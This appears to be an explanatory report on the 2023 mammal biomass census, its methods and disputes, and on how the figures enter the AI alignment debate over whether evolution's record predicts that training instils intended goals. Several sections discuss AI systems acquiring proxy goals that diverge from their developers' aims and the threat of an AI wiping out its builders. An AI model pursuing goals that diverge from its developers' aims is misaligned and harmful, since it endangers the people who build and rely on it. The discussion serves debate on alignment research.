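# Human and livestock share of mammal biomass as a measure of human evolutionary success

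## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

A group's biomass is the combined weight of all its living members. Humans make up about 36% of mammal biomass, their livestock and pets about 59%, and wild mammals, including marine ones, about 5%. These shares come from a 2023 census by biologists in Israel. *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), from the research website Our World in Data, charts them with squares that each stand for 1% of the total, or around 11 million tonnes. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on what natural selection can reveal about the development of advanced AI, opens with a slightly higher figure of more than 96% for humans and livestock together, which is roughly what an earlier census by the laboratory behind the 2023 one implies.

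The biologists wanted a benchmark for conservation. In the debate about AI, their figures bear on whether developers can train a very capable system to have the aims they intended. Nobody has yet trained a system far more capable than people in every respect, so writers on the subject look for precedents, and they most often cite the evolution of human intelligence. That precedent looks encouraging if humans are a spectacular evolutionary success, and biomass is one way to measure that success.

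### Fitness and proxies

Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population differ, some of the differences pass from parent to child, and some of those heritable differences affect how many children an individual leaves. Traits that go with more surviving offspring then become more common, even if the advantage is small. Suppose 1% of a population carries a certain version of a gene, and carriers leave 5% more offspring than everyone else. In the simplest model, where each child copies the version of a single parent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation, and carriers reach half the population after about 94 generations. Biologists say that selection "favours" traits that spread this way, but the process involves no foresight.

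An organism's fitness is its success in passing on copies of its genes. Inclusive genetic fitness, an idea that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964, counts two routes: the organism's own offspring, and its effect on the reproduction of relatives who share those genes. A child carries half of its mother's genes, and a niece carries on average a quarter of her aunt's. A woman who forgoes one child of her own and thereby enables her sister to raise two extra has therefore broken even in genetic terms, and with three extra she has come out ahead. Hamilton's rule gives the general condition. Selection favours helping a relative when

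*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient (one half for full siblings), *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Writers in the AI debate disagree about whether a gene's success lies in its total number of copies or in its share of the gene pool, its relative frequency.

Animals don't work out what will increase their fitness before they act. Selection operated on their behaviour, which came from much simpler wants. In this report, a proxy is something an organism pursues because of its biological make-up, such as food or sex, and whose pursuit led to reproduction in the environment where the want for it evolved. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives an example from the book, which is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,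 a nonprofit. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, and selection left their descendants with a liking for the taste of sugar. Chemists later produced sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. A drink sweetened with it satisfies the want without supplying the energy that sweet food once provided.

The idea predates the argument about AI. A reader's comment beneath Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* traces it to the late 1980s, when the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the view that animals maximise fitness. They argued that animals instead have a collection of specialised psychological adaptations, each tracking something that used to correlate with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. Evolutionary psychologists use "mismatch" for cases where an adaptation no longer works well because the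 environment has changed.

### The evolution analogy

The evolution analogy is the argument that natural selection shaped humans in much the way training shapes an AI system, so the human case shows what to expect from training. A model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated process feeds it an example and adjusts each weight slightly according to whether that weight made the right answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions, the model produces good outputs. The process selects for outputs, so the model ends up with whatever internal dispositions happen to produce good ones. Developers cannot simply write their intended aim into the weights, much as the aim "spread your genes" was never written into the human brain.

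Yudkowsky and Soares defend the analogy in its pessimistic form. Selection favoured reproduction throughout human evolution, but it produced a creature that eats because it is hungry, has sex because sex feels good, and invented contraception once it understood where children come from. Rich people buy yachts with money that could raise a great many children, and few men treat sperm donation as the opportunity it would be if they cared most about spreading their genes. The forum post *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the general argument before discussing it: in the only known case of a process creating general intelligence, the creature's target differed from the process's target, so there is no reason to expect the two to match by default.

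Soares separates two claims that people often conflate. One is that humans do not optimise for inclusive genetic fitness, and regularly trade it off against other things. He tests this with an imaginary offer in which you die now and your atoms are made into something that spreads your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. A creature that cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer it could ever receive, but most people would find it abhorrent.

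Soares's other claim, which he grants is more controversial, is about AI. Suppose an AI's objectives included human good in the way that human values include genetic fitness, as something its various wants tend to promote without aiming at it. Soares thinks the resulting future would not be particularly good, because as the power to satisfy a want grows, satisfying it becomes less likely to promote the thing it stands in for. For example, modern chemists can easily separate sweetness from calories, which hunter-gatherers had little ability to do.

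The first claim is hard to dispute as a description of most people, though some optimists think it understates how much people have always cared about descendants and bloodlines. Human dominance matters mainly to the second claim, because it suggests that a mind can pursue many proxies and still produce, on a huge scale, what the process that made it was selecting for.

The fullest statement of this optimistic answer is Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Cannell argues that evolution's own measure of success is the one that matters, and that humans do extremely well on any reasonable version of it. He concludes that the desires evolution gave people worked well enough by that measure, and that training can be expected to work about as well for the people who build AI.

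### The argument in four steps

Put in terms of biomass, the optimist's answer has four steps, each of which could fail separately.

1. Humans dominate the mammals by weight. (See "How the world's mammals were weighed".)
2. Weight measures evolutionary success. (See "The view that human numbers are beside the point", "The view that evolutionary success has no single scale", "Counting individuals or weighing them", "Geographic range, energy use and persistence as measures" and "Whether livestock count towards human success".)
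3. The motivations that evolution gave humans produced the dominance. (See "Whether evolved motivations produced the growth in human biomass".)
4. AI training will probably turn out the same way. (See "The view that human dominance shows evolution succeeded" and "What the biomass figures support".)

This claim is a reconstruction. Cannell writes about the number of gene copies and regards the exact choice of measure as unimportant. Body mass came up in the discussion below his essay, after a reader called humans "successful" and someone asked what the word meant. The reader proposed the population's total body mass as a good approximation, and added that cattle do better than humans on this measure.

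Step 1 is a measurement, but its result depends on the reference class, the set of organisms a writer compares humans with. Mammals are a favourable choice, because humans are a much smaller share of all animals. The earlier of the two censuses, *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), puts humans at about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon and all animals at about 2 billion, so humans are roughly 3% of the total. Most of the rest is arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) and fish.

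Most of the disagreement is about step 2. Ecologists use biomass to compare species of very different sizes and to gauge their effect on ecosystems. Using it as a yardstick, meaning the quantity by which species are ranked for success, requires a further argument. The human share also depends heavily on how livestock are counted, and three different percentages are correct for different comparisons. Humans and their domesticated animals together make up 95% of mammal biomass, and humans alone make up 36%. If domesticated animals are excluded, humans make up about 86% of the remaining biomass.

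Step 3 is a claim about causes, and the argument depends on it. A species can reach a large total weight for reasons that have little to do with what its members want. Cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes, slightly more than humans, because people breed them for meat and milk. The optimist therefore has to show that humans are a different kind of case. Human hunger, lust and love of children plainly had something to do with human numbers. But those wants existed long before the increase, most of which followed the adoption of agriculture, so something else must at least have contributed.

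Step 4 applies a conclusion about biology to engineering, and the two processes differ in ways that could matter. Human evolution updates its "model" about once every twenty years, with each new generation, whereas a training run may update a model more than once a second. Developers also choose what to train for and can inspect the system during training. Pessimists rely on the same comparison, so an objection to it does not automatically favour them. If selection and training are too dissimilar for human numbers to be reassuring, contraception is also weaker evidence for alarm. Pessimists can still make the more limited claim that the human case proves a divergence from what a process selects for is possible, whatever its probability in AI.

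### Biomass and its units

The biomass of a species is the number of individuals multiplied by their average weight. There were about 7.95 billion people in 2021, and the average person, counting children, weighs about 50 kg, which gives a human biomass of 398 million tonnes (Mt). *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), the census that the headline shares come from, reports about 390 Mt.

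That is wet weight, the weight of the living animal with its water included. Greenspoon and colleagues use it because it is intuitive. Dry weight leaves out the water, which is about two-thirds of a mammal's body, so one divides wet weight by 3. Carbon is about half of what remains, so one divides again by 2. For humans:

390 Mt wet ÷ 3 = 130 Mt dry, and 130 Mt dry ÷ 2 = 65 Mt of carbon.

Bar-On and colleagues report biomass as mass of carbon, so that their figures do not depend on how much water an organism contains. This matters more for a census of all life, which includes both trees and jellyfish, than for a comparison among mammals. Their unit is the gigatonne (Gt), which is 1,000 Mt. The table converts the 2023 wet weights to carbon and lists them beside the 2018 figures.

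| Group | Wet weight, 2023 census (Mt) | Dry weight (Mt) | Carbon (Mt) | Carbon, 2018 census (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 390 | 130 | 65 | 60 |
| Livestock | 630 | 210 | 105 | 100 |
| Wild mammals | 61 | 20 | 10 | 7 |

The conversion factors are approximate. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, a genetics paper that reuses the 2018 data, reports that Bar-On and colleagues assumed that bodies are 70% water. Carbon is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of wet weight, compared with 0.167 under the rule above, and 390 Mt of humans contain about 59 Mt of carbon. This difference is enough to explain the small gap in the first row. The proportionally larger gap for wild mammals arises because the censuses estimated different numbers of animals.

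Percentages are the same in wet weight, dry weight or carbon, as long as every group is measured in the same unit. Mixing units causes large errors. For example, comparing 390 Mt of humans (wet weight) with 7 Mt of wild mammals (carbon) gives a ratio of 56 to 1, while the 2023 wet weights give about 6 to 1. Below, biomass means wet weight unless stated otherwise.

Abundance is the number of living individuals in a group, and geographic range is the area over which a species lives. A more abundant species can have less total biomass. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that there are about 20 million European roe deer and half a million African savanna elephants, but the elephants weigh about three times as much in total. Among wild land mammals, biomass, abundance and range often go together, and most of the biomass belongs to large-bodied species that are also fairly abundant and widespread.

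## How the world's mammals were weighed

Governments count people and farm animals, so estimating their biomass takes little more than multiplying those counts by average body weights. Nobody has counted most wild mammals, so Greenspoon and colleagues devoted most of their work to estimating wild mammal biomass, although it makes up only about a twentieth of the total for all mammals.

### Wild mammals on land

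Greenspoon and colleagues started with the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN)'s Red List, a register of extinction risk. Some entries include an estimate of the species' total population. In April 2019 they found such estimates for 382 land species. They then looked elsewhere for estimates for ten more species, such as the white-tailed deer, that had no total on the Red List but were heavy and widespread enough to matter. Together, these 392 species weigh about 12 Mt.

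To turn numbers into weight they needed an average that included young animals. They assumed that 40% of a wild population is young and that a young animal weighs half as much as an adult:

average weight = 0.6 × adult weight + 0.4 × (adult weight ÷ 2) = 0.8 × adult weight

That left 4,413 species with no count at all. For each of the 392 counted species, they divided the population by the area of its range, which gave an average density in animals per square kilometre. They then fitted a support vector regression, a machine-learning method for predicting a number from several characteristics. It predicts a species' density from its range size, body weight, Red List category, taxonomic order and position in the food chain. For an uncounted species,

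biomass = predicted density × range area × average weight

The common warthog is one of these species. The model implies about 5 million warthogs, and at roughly 60 kg each they weigh 0.3 Mt. All 4,413 species together weigh about 10 Mt, which brings the total for land to 22 Mt.

The model is not accurate for individual species. Greenspoon and colleagues tested it 1,000 times, each time withholding a random tenth of the counted species and predicting their densities. The typical error was 1.7 on a natural logarithmic scale, a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. For species under 1 kg, they used a cruder model that left out range size, because they had few counts of small, widespread animals. Its typical error was 2.3, or a factor of 10.

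These errors also affect the size of the estimate. A model fitted to logarithms predicts roughly the median density, which is lower than the average because a few species are extremely abundant. The standard correction multiplies each prediction by *e* raised to the power σ²/2, where σ is the spread of the errors. With σ = 1.7 the multiplier is 4.2, and with σ = 2.3 it is 14. Most of the modelled weight therefore comes from the correction. If σ for species under 1 kg were 2.5 instead of 2.3, their estimated weight would rise by about 60%. This would add less than 3 Mt to the land total, because these species account for only a fifth of it, around 4 Mt.

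The census omits about 1,500 known land species that had no usable range data. Greenspoon and colleagues treated their weight as negligible because such species are usually rare. They also removed the black rat, the brown rat and the house mouse from the wild total because these live at high densities around people. This makes little difference, since rats and mice together weigh a few hundred thousand tonnes in the census, about a tenth as much as domestic cats, according to Our World in Data.

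The published range for land mammals is 13 to 38 Mt, which Greenspoon and colleagues call a 95% confidence interval. For each counted species, they assumed that the true number lay between half and twice the estimate. For the others, they refitted the model 1,000 times on randomly resampled data. They then added up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, as if every estimate were wrong in the same direction. This method is cautious, but the range still depends on the assumption that a typical count is right to within a factor of two.

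### Whales, people and domesticated animals

Marine mammal biomass could be estimated without a model because only 121 species were counted, of which 72 have global population estimates and another 23 have partial ones. Marine mammals total about 39 Mt, and baleen whales make up some 60% of that. Fin whales total about 8 Mt and sperm whales about 7 Mt, each more than all wild deer combined.

The UN's population figure is reliable, so the average weight of 50 kg is the larger source of error in the human total. If that average is wrong by 5 kg, the total changes by 40 Mt, which is as much as all marine mammals weigh.

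For livestock, Greenspoon and colleagues took 2018 counts of each kind of animal from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They multiplied these counts by typical weights for each region, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes for calculating greenhouse gas emissions.

Dogs are harder to count because many have no owner. The census lists their biomass as roughly 20 Mt, assuming 987 million dogs at 22 kg each, or about 22 Mt. Our World in Data misprints the number of dogs as 987 billion, which would make them about 20 times as heavy as all mammals combined. It also checked the literature and found that estimates of 700 to 900 million dogs are common, so 15 to 20 Mt is more likely.

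| Group | Biomass (Mt) | 95% interval (Mt) | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All livestock | 630 | none given | UN farm counts × regional weights |
| of which cattle | 420 | none given | as above |
| Humans | 390 | none given | UN population × 50 kg |
| Dogs | 20 | none given | literature estimate × 22 kg |
| Domestic cats | 2 | none given | literature estimate × 3.75 kg |
| Wild land mammals | 22 | 13–38 | 392 species counted, 4,413 modelled |
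| Wild marine mammals | 39 | 20–80 | population reports |

The paper's discussion states that dogs, or sheep, outweigh all wild mammals combined, which does not match these figures. Dogs weigh about as much as wild *land* mammals and sheep about twice as much, but both fall well short of the 61 Mt of all wild mammals.

The BioNumbers entry *livestock (cows, pigs, poultry etc) biomass on earth per person*, from a Harvard database of biological quantities, provides a check on the livestock figure by citing the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, who calculated that domesticated animals weighed at least 600 Mt in 2000. Smil also multiplied animal numbers by average weights, so the agreement between the two figures supports the arithmetic and the choice of weights more than the animal counts.

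For mammals, the 2023 figures supersede those that Bar-On and colleagues published in 2018, which many popular charts still use. Most of the increase in the estimate for wild mammals came from marine species. Converted to wet weight, the 2018 estimates were about 18 Mt for wild mammals on land and 24 Mt for those in the oceans, compared with 22 Mt and 39 Mt in 2023.

### The dispute over the land figure

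In *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, a commentary published a few months after the census, the ecologist James Clark (2023) thought the census's errors would "undoubtedly be massive" and traced them to the underlying surveys. Observers can count elephants from the air in the dry season, along flight lines of known length. White-tailed deer are harder to count because they are well camouflaged and avoid the places and times that observers frequent. Camera traps record how active the deer are, but usually can't show how many live in a square kilometre. Red List assessors combine whatever data exist, including dung counts and guesses for some species, and the IUCN warns against treating the resulting numbers as concrete estimates. Clark still thought the attempt worthwhile and accepted that there were few other options for so many species.

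In January 2024 the ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues objected more specifically that the census had badly underestimated both the weight of wild mammals and its own uncertainty. They preferred densities measured in the field. Multiplying these by range area gave 55 Mt for just 158 species, two and a half times the census total for all 4,805.

The two methods give different results because "density" means something different in each. A Red List total divided by range area is an average over the whole range, including the parts where the animal is scarce or absent. A field density comes from a particular study site, and researchers tend to choose sites where the animal is present. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, argue that multiplying field densities by the whole range therefore overestimates the total. They add that the measurements go back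 to 1970, and many populations have declined sharply since.

The best evidence against the field-density method comes from species whose numbers are well known. For the blue wildebeest, one of the most closely monitored species in the world, the method gives ten times the accepted population. For the eastern gray kangaroo, it gives around 500 million animals, or 20 for every person in Australia, compared with about 20 million in the census. Ten such species, all large and heavily surveyed, account for about 85% of the 55 Mt. The other 148 species contribute only about 8 Mt.

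This answer is convincing on the 55 Mt but less convincing on uncertainty. Greenspoon and colleagues defend their factor of two by pointing out that every published interval they found for the heaviest species was narrower. But species with published intervals are likely to be the most carefully surveyed, and the researchers apply the same factor to species whose counts began as an expert's guess. The researchers also expect errors to shrink relative to the total when thousands of species are added together. That is true of independent errors, but not of a bias that affects most species in the same way, such as a tendency among assessors to estimate low for threatened animals. Clark thought the errors were unlikely to cancel out.

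Some of the census's figures may be too low and others too high. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) notes that the kangaroo counts date from 2011 and cover only areas open to commercial harvesting, so the true number may be higher. The same group of biologists has since reduced its estimate for wild boar, which came from the model, from 30 million to 20 million. Wild boar rank second among wild land species in the census by total mass. Santini and his colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the figures for seven of the top ten marine species by total mass. Greenspoon and colleagues rechecked those figures and found a few mistakes, which changed the marine total by less than 1%.

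### How far the shares could move

Humans, livestock and pets together weigh about 1,040 Mt, so even large errors in the wild total have a limited effect on their shares. The table shows the shares under different assumptions, with the 1,040 Mt held fixed.

| Assumption about wild mammals | Wild total (Mt) | Wild share of all mammals | Human share, leaving out domesticated animals |
|---|---|---|---|
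| Both intervals at their lowest | 33 | 3% | 92% |
| Central figures | 61 | 6% | 86% |
| 55 Mt on land, from 158 species only | 94 | 8% | 81% |
| Both intervals at their highest | 118 | 10% | 77% |
| Land total ten times too low | 259 | 20% | 60% |

The central estimate of wild mammals' share is 5.5%, which some sources round to 5% and others to 6%. If the field densities are accepted, 8% is a minimum, because it makes no allowance for the thousands of land species outside the 158. Our World in Data's claim that wild mammals remain "far less than 10%" is too strong, since the upper bounds of the census reach 10%. The last row applies the wildebeest discrepancy to every land species. No one has proposed this, and even then wild mammals would be only a fifth of the total.

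Humans' share of total mammal biomass stays between 34% and 36% across the published intervals, because livestock dominate the rest. The comparison of humans with wild mammals alone varies much more, so an argument that relies on it should present 86% as an estimate, not a measurement. Humans still outweigh wild mammals under every assumption in the table.

### From 1850 to the present

The same laboratory extended its estimates back to 1850 in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 Mt, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 Mt. The Weizmann Institute's press release on the paper, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), gives about 60 Mt for wild mammals today. Wild mammals' share of the total therefore fell from about half to about 5%.

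The paper's abstract states that the biomass of wild mammals fell by more than half. The release describes a 70% decline in wild mammals, but the abstract gives that figure only for marine mammals, whose biomass fell from about 130 Mt to 40 Mt. Industrial whaling, mainly in the mid-20th century, caused most of this marine decline. The blue whale population weighs about 3 Mt today and was more than ten times as abundant before industrial whaling, so this one species may account for around a third of the loss at sea.

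Human biomass has grown by roughly 700% since 1850 and that of domesticated animals by 400%, according to the Weizmann Institute. Working back from the 2023 totals gives about 50 Mt of people and 130 Mt of domesticated mammals in 1850, which together come close to the paper's figure of 200 Mt. Humans made up about an eighth of all mammal biomass in 1850, compared with more than a third now. Most of the dominance the optimist cites is therefore less than two centuries old.

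These numbers differ greatly in reliability. Nature Asia, a site run by the journal's publisher, reports that the historical estimates draw on UN population data and on HYDE, a database that reconstructs past population and land use. The paper's data also include people's heights, body-mass index and ages, so the estimate of human biomass no longer depends on a single average weight of 50 kg. The livestock figures are less reliable the further back they go, though Smil's calculation of at least 170 Mt in 1900 fits the trend.

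There is good reason to doubt the paper's estimate that wild land mammals weighed about 50 Mt in 1850. The Weizmann Institute's release puts the historical biomass of African elephants alone at around 20 Mt, roughly the weight of all wild land mammals today. An older estimate, based on ivory trade records, put the pre-industrial population at about 27 million elephants. At today's average weight of 2.6 tonnes, they would have weighed 70 Mt, more than the paper's total for all wild land mammals. The two elephant figures may refer to different decades, and hunters were killing elephants throughout the period. Still, such a large gap for one of the most conspicuous animals on Earth suggests that the total for thousands of other species could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

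Our World in Data writes that mammal biomass has quadrupled since 1850, from 250 Mt to 1,100 Mt, but its starting figure covers only land mammals. With marine mammals included, biomass rose from about 400 Mt to 1,160 Mt, a little less than threefold.

### Before agriculture

Estimates for earlier periods involve almost no direct counting. The usual source is a 2008 paper by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, who wanted to compare the growth of human biomass with the disappearance of large mammals. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, half of the species heavier than 44 kg died out, including mammoths and giant ground sloths.

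Barnosky, in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, estimated the weight of each extinct or surviving species from its body size. Larger animals live at lower densities, and for large herbivores he used the relationship

log(density) = 1.01 − 0.44 × log(body weight in kg)

Barnosky then assumed that every species occupied between 7% and 9% of its continent. For an Australian herbivore of 500 kg, the formula gives about 0.66 animals per square kilometre. A range of 600,000 square kilometres would therefore hold 400,000 animals, with a total mass of 0.2 Mt. The calculation does not depend on how common the species actually was. Barnosky describes the results as an order-of-magnitude indication, and he varied the densities and ranges to see which conclusions still held.

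The general pattern has held up, though the exact amounts have not. The combined weight of humans and large wild mammals fell sharply between 15,500 and 11,500 years ago, as hunters spread and the climate changed. It then took nearly 10,000 years to recover, almost entirely because humans and their livestock multiplied. Under Barnosky's preferred assumptions, it returned to its earlier level around the start of the Industrial Revolution, then rose far above it as people began to use fossil fuels.

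Barnosky presents his totals as curves on a graph, and later researchers have read them differently. Bar-On and colleagues read the level before the extinctions as 0.02 Gt of carbon, or about 120 Mt of living weight. In *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) read it as about 200 Mt and argue that Barnosky's estimate is much too low on either reading.

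Manzano and colleagues begin with places where large herbivores still live, or where good records exist. The Serengeti supports 11.6 tonnes of wild herbivores per square kilometre. Bison on the North American prairie before 1800 reached about 10.3 tonnes, over 3.1 million square kilometres, which is 32 Mt for one species. The authors estimate that 62 million square kilometres of the world's land could have supported grazing at about 10 tonnes per square kilometre, and they allow 1 tonne for most of the rest:

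(62 million × 10) + (71 million × 1) ≈ 690 Mt

They round this to 700 Mt. They also cite a 2016 study of methane trapped in ancient ice, whose data add up to about 800 Mt. Large herbivores release methane as they digest plants, so the gas gives some independent evidence of how many there were.

The grazing calculation has the same weakness as the 55 Mt estimate for living mammals, because both apply densities from places rich in animals to enormous areas. Manzano and colleagues report averages of 6.8 to 7.8 tonnes for the more productive African reserves, but they chose 10 because fences, farms and blocked migration routes keep many reserves below their natural level. Using 7 tonnes instead lowers the total to about 500 Mt. This is still several times Barnosky's figure under either reading, so much of the criticism still holds.

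Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, analysed the genomes of 139 living species of large mammal. Every mammal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. In a large population the two copies tend to have a more distant common ancestor, so the differences between them can be used to estimate how large the population was at various times in the past. The population had clearly declined in 91% of the species, and most of the fall came in the last 50,000 years. Models based on human arrival fitted the declines better than models based on climate.

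The genomes provide much weaker evidence about total weight. They yield an "effective" population size, a measure of genetic variation that is usually well below the number of living animals, so the researchers needed a conversion factor. Using one based on present-day populations, they estimated that large mammals contained about 0.03 Gt of carbon between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, equivalent to roughly 200 Mt of living weight. When they used a factor based on historical numbers of bison and elephants, the estimate rose to 3 Gt of carbon. That is more than all the animals on Earth contain today, and would average about 135 tonnes of living weight per square kilometre of land, more than ten times the density in the Serengeti. The higher figure is not credible, but the hundredfold difference shows how little the method constrains the total.

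| Estimate of large wild land mammals before the main extinctions | Living weight (Mt) |
|---|---|
| Barnosky, as Bar-On and colleagues read him | 120 |
| Barnosky, as Manzano and colleagues read him | 200 |
| Bergman and colleagues, present-day conversion factor | 200 |
| Manzano and colleagues | 700 |
| Bergman and colleagues, historical conversion factor | 20,000 |

The past weight of large wild land mammals doesn't change today's shares, but it does affect what kind of success they represent. If those mammals once weighed 120 Mt, humans and their animals now weigh almost nine times as much. If they weighed 700 Mt, humans and their animals weigh about one and a half times as much, and people have mostly replaced wild mammals with themselves and their herds rather than adding to the total.

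## The view that human dominance shows evolution succeeded

Cannell wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* in answer to Soares's "sharp left turn" prediction. Soares expects that an AI system will eventually become much more capable across many fields at once, and that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. His main analogy is human evolution, in which people became able to reason about genetic fitness but kept their old desires. Cannell accepts most of this description of human behaviour but denies that it describes a failure.

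The essay is still a standard reference for this position. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes responds to it and six other posts in his review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

### Judging by the score

Cannell treats natural selection as an optimiser, a process that pushes the world in a consistent direction, and scores it by the number of copies of human genes. Extinction scores 0, a typical great ape species scores 1, which he considers a mild success, and humans score more than 10,000. Population estimates support the human score. There are roughly 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees and about 8 billion people, or between 27,000 and 80,000 people for each chimpanzee. People have inflated this ratio by hunting apes and clearing their forests, but even if there were ten times as many chimpanzees, humans would still outnumber them by thousands to one.

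Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which means criticising one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs. A brain that worked out the genetic consequences of every meal would probably do worse than one that just gets hungry. Cannell points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thinks no design could do better on so little power than a bundle of simpler wants. The same reply applies to the cravings for ice cream and Doritos that, according to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares cite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For Cannell, a taste for ice cream would matter only if it lowered the score.

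He makes the argument more formally in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue with a forum user who goes by TekhneMakre. Let B(W) be how well a state of the world W satisfies what human brains want, and let E(W) be how well it scores on human genetic fitness. Then

W[T] = opt(W[0], B(W))

E(W[T]) = large

The first line means that people produced the present world, W[T], by reshaping an earlier one, W[0], to suit their wants. The second means that the present world scores very high on fitness. If the two goals had conflicted badly, about 10,000 years of pursuing B would have driven E down, so Cannell concludes that any mismatch has had little net effect. He gives a similar answer to readers who suspect that human wants served fitness only in the environment where they evolved. That environment largely disappeared about 10,000 years ago, and human numbers then rose enormously.

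This is good evidence of what human wants have led to so far, but weaker evidence of what people want. TekhneMakre replies that technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any goal. People who want comfort and safety need farms and medicine, and a larger population is partly a by-product. E could therefore be high now and still fall once people have other ways of getting what they want. Cannell objects that this argument assumes the fall it is meant to demonstrate. He is right that a forecast is not evidence, but TekhneMakre also cites present facts about contraception and sperm donation, and some people's hope of leaving biology behind altogether. These facts don't show that E will fall, but they do suggest that many people would not try to prevent it.

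Cannell thinks that examples like these are at the wrong level. He judges the species as a whole, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection works through the failures of the rest. He also argues that humans have several safeguards against failing to reproduce. Besides the ordinary drives, some people consciously pursue descendants, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay. If the other drives failed too often, the genes behind this behaviour would become more common.

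One reader of the essay applied the same reasoning to falling birth rates, arguing that groups that have many children will replace groups that have few. Another reader agreed that this would happen within "a few handfuls of generations", but doubted that evolutionary timescales are still the ones that matter. This is a serious problem for Cannell's last layer of protection, because ten generations is at least two centuries, and people could change or replace their own biology much sooner.

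### Weight as a count of gene copies

The essay's figure of 10,000 comes from counting individuals. The biomass argument appears in a comment from a separate forum discussion. The comment is almost certainly also Cannell's, since it repeats the comparison with apes in very similar terms. According to the comment, humans make up "almost half of the land mammal biomass" and their domesticated food animals make up the other half.

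That overstates the human share. Even when marine mammals are left out, humans make up only about 37% of mammal biomass in both the 2018 and the 2023 census. The correction barely weakens the argument, since more than a third is still a very large share for one species among several thousand.

The comment suggests that biomass may be a better estimate of genetic success than the number of individuals, because larger animals have more cells and therefore more copies of their genes. If cells are about the same size in all mammals, a 50 kg person contains about 2,500 times as many copies as a 20 g mouse, and the total weight of a species gives a rough count of its gene copies. Whether selection favours copies of this kind is a further question. (See "Counting individuals or weighing them".)

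Weight also supports the optimist's view better than headcount does. Our World in Data reports that rodents and bats make up over 90% of mammals by number, so small animals dominate any count of all mammals, though according to the comment there are almost as many humans as bats and slightly more humans than rats.

The reader who proposed total body mass as a measure of success beneath Cannell's essay relied on a chart from the web comic xkcd. According to explain xkcd's *1338*, the chart shows the world's land mammals as blocks of one million tons each, coloured to distinguish humans, their pets and livestock, and wild animals. Its figures are rough. It puts rats at 2 million tons, based on 4 billion rats at half a kilogram each, which is several times the 2023 census figure for rats and mice together. Cattle come first on this measure, but the reader discounted them because people breed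 them for food, and so was already judging success by more than weight.

### Why Cannell thinks any reasonable measure will do

The main objection to Cannell's measure is that selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency, whatever happens to the total number of copies. He replies that his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure, as long as humans don't count as a failure. He compares a disaster in which an AI wipes out the people who built it with one in which a brain wipes out the genes that built it. Humans are far from extinct by number, weight or gene copies, so the second disaster has not happened.

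Pessimists also have some reason to want humans to count as a success. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the claim of an alignment failure only makes sense if humans are in some way the "winners" of evolution. Otherwise, species that never became such capable agents might be more relevant.

Cannell's standard for success is very low. He would count it as a partial success if the future held only a few million people, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations. One reader guessed that the future would achieve about 1% of the maximum possible value by evolution's measure. Cannell answered that the richest people have about $100 billion, and nobody calls them failures at being wealthy even though the attainable maximum might be $100 trillion.

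If only extinction counts as failure, Cannell is right that the choice of measure hardly matters. But he also writes that the AI equivalent of human success would be "the positive singularity of our wildest dreams". That claim holds only if humans score very high, and their score depends heavily on the measure and the reference class. Humans outnumber chimpanzees by tens of thousands to one, but they make up about a third of mammal biomass and only about 3% of animal biomass. The argument that the choice of measure hardly matters is therefore much better support for the claim that AI won't wipe people out than for the claim that AI will go wonderfully.

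Measures that give the same result for the past can also give different results for the future. As another reader pointed out, the history of life so far looks the same whether evolution maximises copies of DNA molecules or copies of the same information in any form. If people replaced their bodies with digital minds, the score could fall to zero on the molecular measure but stay high on the informational one. Cannell thinks the information is obviously what matters, but we can't tell from the historical record. Developers face a similar difficulty when an AI behaves well in training, because its behaviour may be consistent with several goals that would lead to very different results later.

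The success Cannell measures this way is also provisional, since a species with 8 billion members scores zero once it dies out. One participant in the discussion of biomass agreed that if humanity goes extinct, its apparent genetic success will have been false. A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* went further and called Cannell's argument "a bit circular", saying it assumes AI is not a real threat to human survival. This goes too far, because humans have flourished until now whether or not AI is dangerous. However, for nearly all of that time, people could not build anything capable of replacing them.

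### The missing ruins

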